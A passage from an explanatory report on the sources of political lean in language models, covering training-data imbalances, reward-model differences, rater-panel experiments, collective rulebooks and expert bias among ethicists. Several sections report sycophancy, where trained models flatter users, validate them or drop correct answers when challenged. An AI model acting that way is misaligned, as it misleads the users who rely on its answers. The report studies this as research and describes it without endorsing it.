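| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, base model | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base model | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base model | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

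Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and about 6.3. The true imbalance may be larger, because on a test set of American news articles the labelling models correctly labelled 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often labelling the rest neutral. One possible reason is that the models lean left themselves and so label left-leaning text as neutral. Ceron and colleagues also did a separate count in three base-model datasets, based on the known leanings of news outlets, and found an imbalance in the same direction in all three.

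The imbalance is greatest in the post-training data, although a smaller share of that data is political. The example answers in that data could therefore push a model left before raters compare any answers.

Ceron and colleagues then tested whether models' positions match those in their training data. They gave the models 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement, for example, proposed free childcare at least three days a week. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, across 72 combinations of wording and instructions. They grouped the results into eight issues and scored each from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support). They scored the documents on the same issues by comparing how many supported and opposed each policy.

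The correlation between models and data averaged 0.88. The correlation was already 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model, and it rose only slightly in Olmo 3's later versions. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which wasn't statistically significant.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Three problems weaken the 0.88 correlation as evidence that the models learned their politics from their training text.

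The estimates are very imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. Falcon 2's confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, or from a moderate relationship to a nearly perfect one. The average also depends heavily on one model family, since five of the seven model-dataset pairs come from Olmo 3.

The correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a model leans. Some of the eight policies are left-wing, such as expanding the welfare state, and others are right-wing, such as restricting migration. Suppose a dataset scored 0.6 on each of four left-wing policies and −0.2 on each of four right-wing ones, while a model scored 0.1 and −0.1. The correlation would be 1, even though the model was almost neutral. Much of the 0.88 may therefore arise only because the models and the data both tend to favour left-wing policies over right-wing ones.

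Finally, the datasets are too similar to tell which one influenced a model. Ceron and colleagues chose models with different training data, but the positions in the four base-model datasets still had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably correlate well even with a dataset it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not proof of cause.

These limits help explain why the two studies point to different stages. Ceron and colleagues found that base models lean in the same direction as their training text, but often only slightly. Olmo 3's base model had no clear position on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. The positions of a model with a slight lean can correlate strongly with those in left-leaning text and still fall near the centre of a scale of American voters.

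The studies also tested different models on different questions. A base model could support free childcare, an ordinary proposal in much of Europe, and still give mixed answers about American gun laws. The most likely explanation so far is that training text often sets the direction of the lean and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. But only Olmo 3 had published data from every stage, so nobody can yet check this explanation across many model families.

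### Changing the text

In an experiment reported in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with several models about statements from the Political Compass Test. The models accepted arguments from left-wing users more often than from right-wing users, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because it lets the state overreach.

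The researchers then trained models further on 52,304 shared articles, using either the Wikipedia versions or those from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Changing the political source material could largely erase the left-wing advantage or reverse it. No rater chose between answers in this training, so text alone can change which side's arguments a model accepts. The effect might be smaller if the same articles were a tiny part of the original training text instead of the last thing the model learned from.

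Barmettler uses Swiss evidence to argue against training text as the cause of the political lean. Chinese and Western models gave similar political answers when questioned in German, although their developers presumably trained them on different text. Barmettler therefore considers RLHF or DPO the leading explanation. This is an inference, since the study didn't compare models before and after those steps. The similarity between Ceron and colleagues' datasets also weakens the inference, because separately collected text can contain much the same politics. Another possible explanation is that Chinese and Western developers train their models on answers from the same few assistants.

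### The same preferences, different reward models

Even if two companies used the same raters' judgments, their reward models could favour different values. Christian and colleagues showed this by having reward models score every item in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual success and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the original language models before they were trained to score answers.

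To test whether more preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, with the same settings for Llama and Gemma. With 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the difference narrowed only during the first third of training. Countering the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

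The gap was also striking in another team's Llama and Gemma reward models, which were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and the method may have preserved the model's values too.

These values don't correspond neatly to American parties. In a second test, Llama's reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma's favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists have linked care and fairness more with American liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity more with conservatives, so each family had a mixture. The experiments therefore don't show that Llama or Gemma makes a reward model more Democratic, but they do show that comparing two panels requires using the same base model for both, and that the result might not hold for another base model.

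### Partisan patterns inside Llama

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern of internal activity that distinguished Republican text from Democratic text. Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and measured how far each sentence shifted the model's activity along this pattern.

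The base model's completions were one-sided, some leaning left and others right. Its completion of the abortion sentence called access "a right, not a privilege", while another said that Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance, would be "a disaster for the American people". The instruction-tuned version's completion described abortion as complex and gave arguments from different perspectives. The tuned version's internal scores covered less than a quarter of the base model's range. Five components that Tam had linked to political content were sometimes active in the base model but never in the tuned one.

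Tam first found the partisan pattern in the tuned model, so it was still there after post-training. Post-training seems to have taught the model to write neutrally without removing the information that distinguishes the parties. This helps explain how a model can seem balanced to one user and partisan to another, since something in the conversation might bring the pattern back into use.

In the internal comparison, the pattern came from the tuned model, so a high or low score in the base model doesn't necessarily mean that the base model was processing something as Republican or Democratic. The difference in the written answers is easier to interpret, but it comes from one small model and 84 prompts.

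Tam suggests that this result is compatible with the leftward shift in surveys, because surveys force the model to pick a side. That is probably part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because ordinary Americans also saw a left slant in the longer answers of many commercial models. Post-training may have made Llama's prose more neutral than that of some other models.

Tam also notes that Meta didn't use reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1. Meta used example answers, DPO and *rejection sampling*, in which a model writes several answers and only the best is used for training. If Llama 3.1's survey answers moved left during post-training, RLHF in the strict sense can't have caused the shift.

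### Example answers or comparisons?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tests which part of post-training affects a model's opinions, using copies of small Llama and Qwen models saved as training progressed. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training on example answers changed the models quickly. The WildChat dataset came from real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. The Alpaca dataset contained mostly supportive answers, and training on it raised the supportive share by 15 points. The creators of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a position on immigration.

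Training on comparisons between answers usually shifted the models' political positions less than training on example answers did. When the researchers continued training on two popular sets of preference data, one of which came from the crowdworkers who rated answers for Anthropic's early assistant, the models' positions stayed roughly the same. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. A rater who strongly favours immigration can't pass that opinion on to the model by choosing between two answers that take the same position on it.

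This is some of the most relevant evidence on raters, because real people made the comparisons in one of the two datasets. It suggests that raters' influence on political positions can be small. But Bhatia and colleagues overstate this when they call the changes minimal in general. With the other dataset, UltraFeedback, one training method raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points and another raised them by 20. Both increases are larger than the increase in support for immigration caused by Alpaca's examples.

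The researchers then made artificial preference data in which the two answers always took opposite sides. They tested DPO, a variant called SimPO, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. When the supportive answer always won, the share of supportive answers on immigration from the small Llama model rose by 53 points with DPO, 15 with SimPO and none with PPO. PPO probably had no effect because of its penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. A study that used PPO with a strong penalty to compare two panels might therefore find that the choice of panel had no effect, even if the panels disagreed completely.

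Training a model on a small number of example answers about one subject can shift its political lean on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 questions about economics. When the answers favoured free markets and low public spending, the model also moved right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left. Even answers meant to be balanced moved it somewhat to the right.

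Political content wasn't necessary for the effect. Graham and colleagues got a similar result with 100 questions about music, answered either by a country music fan with a conservative manner or by a progressive fan of pop, indie and hip-hop. Answers in a chatbot's usual tone had weaker effects than more distinctive writing. Commercial example sets are much larger and more varied, so their slants may partly cancel out. Still, anyone who writes the examples, or another model that generates them, can influence political answers without writing about politics.

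### Preference data that no person judged

The term "preference data" suggests that somebody preferred one answer to another, but this isn't always true. Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a useful case because its developers published the data and explained how they made it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe about 260,000 pairs of answers for the Instruct version, the one intended for ordinary chat. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the breakdown:

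- For about 125,000 pairs, nobody and nothing compared the answers. The developers took one answer from Qwen3 32B and another from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth of the size, and counted the larger model's answer as better.
- For another 125,000, a GPT model compared answers from several models. The developers deliberately included weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one.
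- The remaining 10,000 covered longer conversations. The developers again counted a stronger model's final reply as better than a weaker model's.

Ettinger and colleagues mention no human raters in their account of these comparisons. Models also wrote many of the example answers, and the developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. If Olmo 3 moved left during this part of its training, the politics of paid raters at the Allen Institute couldn't explain it.

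People still influenced Olmo 3 in other ways. Users of earlier chatbots wrote many of the questions. Staff designed the data mixtures, partly by "expert intuition", and tried out candidate models in "vibe tests". They nearly always preferred shorter, more direct answers, and accepted lower scores on some mathematics tests to get them. Olmo 3's panel therefore consisted of staff who judged whole models, rather than raters who judged individual answers.

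Ceron and colleagues counted 4.46 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the preference data. Both answers in a pair could lean the same way, so this ratio doesn't show that left-leaning answers were preferred over right-leaning ones. A model could still learn from how the preferred answers discuss a subject, and those answers came from other companies' models.

The evidence is clearer that this kind of data can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that a small Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the next stage of training. Training only on the pairs of Qwen answers, which involved no judge, increased the rate more than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. Sycophancy can make a model sound liberal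 when talking to a liberal and conservative when talking to a conservative, though it isn't itself a political lean.

Human raters may still have influenced Olmo 3 indirectly. OpenAI presumably used human judgments to train GPT-4.1, and some of those raters' preferences could have passed into Olmo 3 through GPT-4.1's answers. GPT-4.1's training text and the rules that OpenAI's staff wrote could have influenced Olmo 3 in the same way. Researchers can separate these influences only by changing one at a time, as a few experiments have done with the rater panel. Replacing the Allen Institute's staff would not remove any of GPT-4.1's influence on Olmo 3.

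## What happens to a model when only the panel is changed?

In the few experiments close to this test, changing whose preferences a model learned from usually changed the model. But the experiments with real raters measured things like tone instead of political opinions, and those that measured political opinions used simulated raters or survey answers. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how real raters' politics affect a model's politics.

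To measure a panel effect, researchers have to start from the same model, show both panels the same answers, give them the same instructions and collect the same number of judgments from each. Because training involves chance, they also need to know how much two models differ when both are trained by the same kind of panel. A 5-point gap between a model trained by liberals and one trained by conservatives is little evidence of a panel effect if two models trained by liberals can also differ by 5 points.

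### Training on liberals' and conservatives' ratings

Among studies with real raters, the one by Ali and colleagues came closest to changing only the panel. They took prompts about gender from existing safety and bias datasets and had a small model without safety filtering answer them. For some of the answers, they told the model to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. The 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five of the 1,761 answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About 54% of the participants were liberal or fairly liberal, and 19% were conservative or fairly conservative.

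Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a better rating for emotional awareness. If half the liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would. The paper's abstract gives 27.9%, but the detailed results list that number under sensitivity. The odds differed by only 6% for toxicity, which could easily be chance. Raters also disagreed a lot within each group. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, liberals scored 0.39 for their toxicity ratings and conservatives 0.33.

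The researchers then used DPO to train two versions of each of seven small models, one on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and one on an equal number of ratings from conservatives. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers and rated the liberal-trained versions emotionally aware about 5 percentage points more often. Toxicity did not differ significantly between the versions.

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of raters, but the table shows that this depends on the outcome measured. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and emotional awareness scores are shares of answers. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method.

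| What changed | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | not significant | 0.046 |
| Female or male raters | 0.035 | not significant |
| All ratings kept, or majority vote | 0.084 | not reported |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | not reported |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

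The technical choices mattered more than the choice of raters for toxicity. But for emotional awareness, choosing liberal rather than conservative raters made nearly as much difference as choosing DPO over GRPO. That effect of the raters' politics is also large compared with the overall gain from training, which was only about 8 points when the models were trained on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings.

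Keeping every rating may help partly because it provides more data, since each answer had about three raters. But more data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings also left one per answer and reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all (0.229 against 0.242).

Oddly, conservatives rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored worse. Generous scoring alone can't explain this, because DPO learns only which of two answers was rated higher, and adding a point to every answer doesn't change the order. The two groups may have preferred different answers, or they may have seen different ones. The 208 conservatives gave 1,040 ratings for emotional awareness, so they rated at most 59% of the answers. Ali and colleagues say they matched the number of ratings from each group, but they don't say whether they matched the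 answers.

GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness may also be closer to the liberals'. The researchers compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they don't report the experts' politics. Conservative judges might have preferred the conservative-trained models.

Ali and colleagues did not measure the models' political opinions. A model can become more sympathetic towards a user who mentions an abortion without changing its position on abortion law. The study is therefore evidence that raters' politics can affect a model's manner, but whether they also affect its political opinions remains open.

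### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) measured political opinions, but they simulated the people giving feedback. They took the 500 Pew questions in their training set that most divided Democrats from Republicans and had a model write eight answers to each. Simulated users then picked the best and worst answers. They trained one copy of the model on the choices of a pool that was 90% Democrats, and the other on the choices of a pool that was 90% Republicans.

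The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. The researchers repeated the training five times for each model. Every time, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats.

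Some of the disagreement between copies is probably noise. In a side experiment with an even smaller Qwen model, copies that learned from separate audiences disagreed on 31.9% of the questions. When both copies learned from users who resembled the whole public, they still disagreed on 3.8%, which is a rough estimate of the noise. In the main experiment, gentler training of the Qwen and Mistral models produced disagreement on only 3–4% of the questions, so the panel may have had hardly any effect at that setting.

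The simulated users are also much more partisan than real people. Each simulated Democrat prefers whichever available answer is most popular among Democrats, and each simulated Republican does the same for Republicans. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and people prefer answers they agree with:

| Panel | Real people preferring the supportive answer | Simulated users preferring it |
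|---|---|---|
| 90% Democratic | 58% | 90% |
| 90% Republican | 42% | 10% |

The two simulated panels are 80 points apart, while real ones would be only 16 points apart. Real panels could still produce very different models, because they have opposite majorities and strong optimization enlarges a majority. But Törnberg and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test, and the 41% figure isn't an estimate of what would happen with real raters.

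They also tested whether feedback on some subjects affects answers on others by leaving one broad area at a time out of training. On questions from the missing area, the Qwen copies still disagreed 34–40% of the time, and on average their differences followed party lines in every run. The differences between Mistral copies followed party lines consistently only on economic policy and welfare, and those between GPT-OSS copies varied with the subject and wording. So in some models, a panel could influence positions on subjects it never judged.

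A company's own users can act as a partisan panel, even if it hires no raters. Törnberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each developer trained its model on its own users' feedback, the models could move further apart. In a side experiment, mixing in feedback from the wider public reduced this effect, but the researchers ran each condition only once.

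### Training on the survey answers of real groups

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) took Americans' opinions from Pew surveys. GPT-OSS-120B turned each survey question into a chat message and wrote replies arguing for each option. A reply counted as better if it supported a group's most common survey answer, and the respondents never saw or judged the replies themselves.

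The researchers made separate versions of four models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for 13 groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. After DPO, the models trained on Democrats' answers picked the Democrats' most common answer to 53% of new questions, up from 40%. For Republicans, the figure rose from 35% to 42%. The same amount of data moved all four models further towards Democrats than towards Republicans. The models' existing lean may have made this easier, or Republicans' answers may have been harder to learn for some other reason. Either way, equal numbers of judgments from each party may not have equal influence.

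The models also differed much more by party than by some other traits. On questions where the two parties' most common answers differed, each party's models chose that party's answer 27 percentage points more often than the other party's models did. For marital status, the gap was 7 points. If this pattern holds for real raters, having too many liberals on a panel should affect a model's opinions more than having too many single people.

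The training also had effects outside politics. Zhao and colleagues showed the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided they had. Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four models more validating towards the writer, and training on Republicans' answers made all four less so. Almost none of the posts gave any clue to the writer's politics.

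The researchers also asked factual questions and then challenged the models' answers. The Democrat-trained models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on about 10% of the questions, and the Republican-trained models on about 13%. These results don't show that Democrats are kinder or more stubborn than Republicans, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote the replies for both sides and may have written more warmly or firmly in favour of some positions than others. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

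### A rulebook that the public helped to write

A developer can also change who writes the rules instead of changing the raters. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, working with Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited 1,002 Americans who matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't implement.

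To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, then multiplied the shares who agreed in each group. A statement with 90% support in both groups scored 0.81, above the effective cutoff of about 0.72. One with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scored 0.57 and was left out, although most people in both groups agreed with it. This method keeps out rules that either group strongly dislikes, so it was unlikely to produce a partisan rulebook.

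Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their rulebook. One followed the public's rules and the other followed the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude. The training text, the human judgments of helpfulness and the random seeds were the same. The two rulebooks shared about half their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of disabled people.

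On the OpinionQA survey questions, the rules written by a cross-section of the American public did not measurably change which ideological groups the model matched best. They lowered its match with every group, from very liberal to very conservative, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often.

The public's model also showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The two models performed about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge.

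This experiment is good evidence that new authors don't necessarily change a model's political lean. It can't show whether the raters matter, because both models learned from the same human judgments. The models also interpreted the rules during training, so a political lean in their interpretation could have affected both versions.

Rules that reward one side's arguments can change a model's political lean. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) broke Claude's constitution into 329 criteria and had language models score answers on the 89 most relevant. They raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones by the same amount. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and trained a model to imitate it. All three models they tested became more conservative, including on topics left out of the training.

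This result shows that a consistent preference for one side's arguments can move a model even when the prompts and the available answers stay the same. No person judged those answers, so this isn't a panel effect, but a one-sided panel could have a similar influence if its members' choices followed their politics closely enough.

### A panel that resembles the public

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative panel produces a model that better fits the public's rules. They used judgments from PRISM, the international dataset of scored conversations. They trained copies of the same Llama base model on four versions of the data:

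- judgments from all 1,394 usable participants
- judgments from 230 people whom PRISM's creators had marked as a representative American sample
- judgments from 145 people chosen by *sortition*, a lottery with quotas that is common in citizens' assemblies
- everyone's judgments, with more weight for people whom the lottery was more likely to choose

GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the 75 rules from Huang and colleagues' experiment. It ranked the model trained on data from the 145 people above the one trained on data from everyone 61.8% of the time, and the weighted version above the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time.

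That difference suggests that representativeness wasn't the main reason for the small panel's success. If it had been, the weighted version should have improved by a similar amount, because the weights give each kind of person the same average influence as they would have in a panel chosen by the lottery. The 145 people also brought their own prompts, which may have been more useful for following these particular rules. Training used each of their comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool. Sana and colleagues shortened the training to check whether this mattered, and the ranking stayed the same. Their main comparison didn't include a model trained on judgments from 145 people picked without quotas, which would have been a useful control.

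The quotas covered age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, but not politics. Only 56 of the 145 participants were in the United States, so a panel can match Americans on seven traits and still consist mostly of people from elsewhere. The experiment shows that choosing different raters can change a model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of choosing more conservatives.

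### How the designs compare

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Politics, gender or ethnicity of real raters | Starting model, number of ratings, pool of answers | Toxicity and emotional awareness |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Party mix of simulated users | Starting model, questions, candidate answers | Political survey answers |
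| Zhao and colleagues | Group whose survey answers defined the better reply | Starting model, questions within each trait, number of comparisons | Match with the group's opinions, sycophancy |
| Huang and colleagues | Authors of the rulebook | Training text, human judgments, settings | Political survey answers, stereotyping, ability |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Reward for liberal and conservative arguments | Prompts, candidate answers, training method | Political lean of written answers |
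| Sana and colleagues | Selection or weighting of real raters | Starting model, training method, number of training steps | Fit with the public's rules |

None of these experiments compares a panel of experts with a panel of paid raters. The evidence that ethicists lean left therefore can't yet be connected to a measured change in a model.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would sort real raters by politics and measure the political opinions of the models they train. Researchers could recruit 900 Americans, ask them about their party, ideology and views on issues such as guns and immigration, and form nine panels of 100. Three panels would be liberal, three conservative and three as mixed as the public. Each type of panel needs repeating because if models trained by different liberal panels disagreed with each other as much as with conservative-trained models, the raters'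 politics wouldn't explain the difference.

Every panel would compare the same 10,000 pairs of answers. Most pairs should cover ordinary subjects, as in commercial training, because a panel that judged only political answers would influence the model's politics more than a real panel does. The answers in some political pairs should take opposite sides, while those in others should differ only in emphasis, such as whether gun deaths or the right to bear arms comes first.

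These nine panels would use their own judgment. Another nine, made up in the same way, would follow a detailed rulebook like those companies give their raters. Comparing the two sets would show how much of the raters' political influence remains when they follow detailed instructions. With 18 panels, the experiment would need 180,000 comparisons. At one minute each and $15.50 an hour, the minimum Huang and colleagues paid their raters, wages would total about $46,500.

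The experiment should start with base models, since a finished assistant has already learned from its developer's panel and rulebook. Aldahoul and colleagues also found a nearly even mix of answers in base models, which leaves room to detect movement in either direction. All the models would first learn from the same example answers. Researchers should use at least two families of base model, because the same preferences can produce different results in each. They should also vary the strength of optimization, since very weak or very strong settings can hide differences between panels.

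Survey questions, with the options in several orders, would provide one measure of the results. Liberal and conservative readers should also judge the models' written answers without knowing which panel trained which model. Testing for sycophancy and changes in tone would be worthwhile too, since Zhao and colleagues found side effects that political questions alone wouldn't have revealed.

Researchers could use the same pairs of answers to test the effect of using experts as raters. They would recruit ethicists and ordinary raters with the same mix of political views, so that a difference between the resulting models couldn't come from politics alone. The hardest step would be finding enough conservative ethicists.

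A company could run a cheaper version of this test with judgments it already has. It could ask its past raters about their politics through the supplier, so that it never saw their names, and then retrain a model with liberals' and conservatives' judgments weighted equally. The raters would have seen different answers, so this test would be less controlled than the one above. But it would use the prompts, rulebook and training method behind a real product, which no published experiment on raters' politics has done.

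## Is a politically one-sided panel a less reliable one?

A one-sided panel is probably less reliable on questions that evidence can't settle, because its members share blind spots that people with other politics might notice. But we can't conclude from the panel's politics that any particular judgment is wrong. If a liberal panel prefers answers that favour gun control, the reason could be prejudice against gun owners, knowledge of research on gun deaths, or a defensible view about how to weigh safety against liberty.

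### How shared politics could hide errors

Peters and colleagues argue that philosophers need critics more than scientists do. Scientists can usually test a claim by experiment, but no experiment can settle whether abortion is murder or whether economic equality is just. Philosophers rely on intuition and on each other to find mistakes, and a mistake that suits nearly everyone in the field may go unnoticed. In *Implicit bias, ideological bias, and epistemic risks in philosophy*, Peters criticizes philosophers who study bias in their field for concentrating on race and gender and overlooking politics.

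Peters and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gampa and others in which liberals and conservatives judged whether arguments were logically sound. Both groups often judged an argument by whether they believed its conclusion, so each was better at finding flaws in arguments for the other side's beliefs. For example, someone might argue that all laws that save lives are just and some gun laws are just, so some gun laws save lives. The conclusion doesn't follow, because those gun laws might be just for some other reason, but a supporter of gun control is more likely than an opponent to miss the flaw.

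De Block and Lemeire (2017), in *Is de filosofie te links?* ("Is philosophy too left-wing?"), start from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others. On this theory, people are good at defending what they already believe and attacking what they reject, so a group reasons well only if its members disagree. De Block and Lemeire expect a shortage of conservatives to weaken left-wing arguments, because fewer people test them. They also expect the few remaining conservatives to face a heavier burden of proof and to be less likely to include a really good philosopher.

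A politically one-sided panel could affect a model even if its members try to be fair. Ethicists who write guidance for a balanced answer on guns might include the best conservative argument they know, without realising that a gun-rights advocate would consider it weak. De Block and Lemeire report that when a philosophy blog asked which positions academics were afraid to defend, the answers included gun ownership, limits on immigration and opposition to abortion. Anthropic trains Claude not to take sides on these three subjects.

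Their main example of a premature consensus is a dispute about heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that IQ is fairly heritable, and that social programmes therefore couldn't simply remove the gap in average scores between Black and White Americans. The biologist Richard Lewontin replied that genes and environment interact, so nobody can neatly separate their effects. He added that nobody can infer the cause of a difference between two populations from heritability within one.

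Most philosophers sided with Lewontin. De Block and Lemeire point out that nobody raises his first objection when someone attributes a difference to discrimination. Their complaint about double standards is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the consensus is wrong. Lewontin's second objection is correct whatever the politics of the person making it.

### The case for trusting the experts

One reply is that experts lean left because they have studied the arguments. Several philosophers surveyed by Peters and colleagues gave this explanation. One wrote that "conservative ideas tend to lose in fair competition", and another compared the rejection of conservative positions to biologists' rejection of creationism. De Block and Lemeire discuss a similar argument from the economist Paul Krugman, who borrowed a comedian's line that reality has a liberal bias.

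De Block and Lemeire accept that evolutionary biology doesn't need creationists, because rebutting them takes time and wouldn't improve the theory. But biology has established methods and findings that creationism contradicts, while philosophers disagree about what their own basic findings are. Conservatives and progressives also both doubt some mainstream science. In the United States, conservatives are more sceptical of it on evolution and climate change, and progressives on fracking and nuclear power. It's also hard to know whether right-leaning views have competed fairly in philosophy when many philosophers say they would hold such views against a paper or a job candidate.

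Peters and colleagues add that even a mistaken minority can be useful, because it forces the majority to remember why it holds its view. This benefit is limited in a small panel, since a company with six advisers can't give a place to every view that might provoke a good rebuttal.

Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, offers four reasons to expect bioethicists to disagree with the public:

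- They have training in ethical theory and medical ethics.
- They can be freer from emotional and irrational biases.
- They rely on research and consider long-term effects.
- They have practice in balancing values such as autonomy and justice.

About half of Americans support paying organ donors, while most bioethicists oppose it. On Gregg's account, bioethicists could differ from the public because of something they have learned, perhaps about the pressures on poor donors. Gregg thinks experts should move towards the public only where information and debate have substantially improved public opinion.

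Gregg also expects bioethicists to nudge society towards "more ethical and humane practices" by taking progressive positions. Someone who doubts that progressive positions are more humane would want an argument that they are, and a field where few people share that doubt may not produce a careful one. In *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public*, Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine (2024) take a middle position. They find it unsurprising that people who spend years on ethical questions reach unusual conclusions, but warn that academics may moralise and turn some common opinions into taboos.

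### Are ethicists harder to mislead?

Gregg's claim that experts are less prone to irrational biases is the easiest of the four to test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which hypothetical cases were presented affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. They then tried to find philosophers who could resist such effects.

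*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem in random order: diverting the trolley with a switch, and pushing or dropping a person into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as morally equivalent if they saw the switch first, and 56% if they saw it second. That subgroup had only 99 people, but its results show no sign that specialists were less affected by the order.

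Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would definitely save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each programme, and others read how many would die under the same programmes. The table combines the results for this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident.

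| Participants | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other graduates | 43% | 83% |

Telling participants to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering didn't reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among participants who were familiar with the problems or claimed expertise in them.

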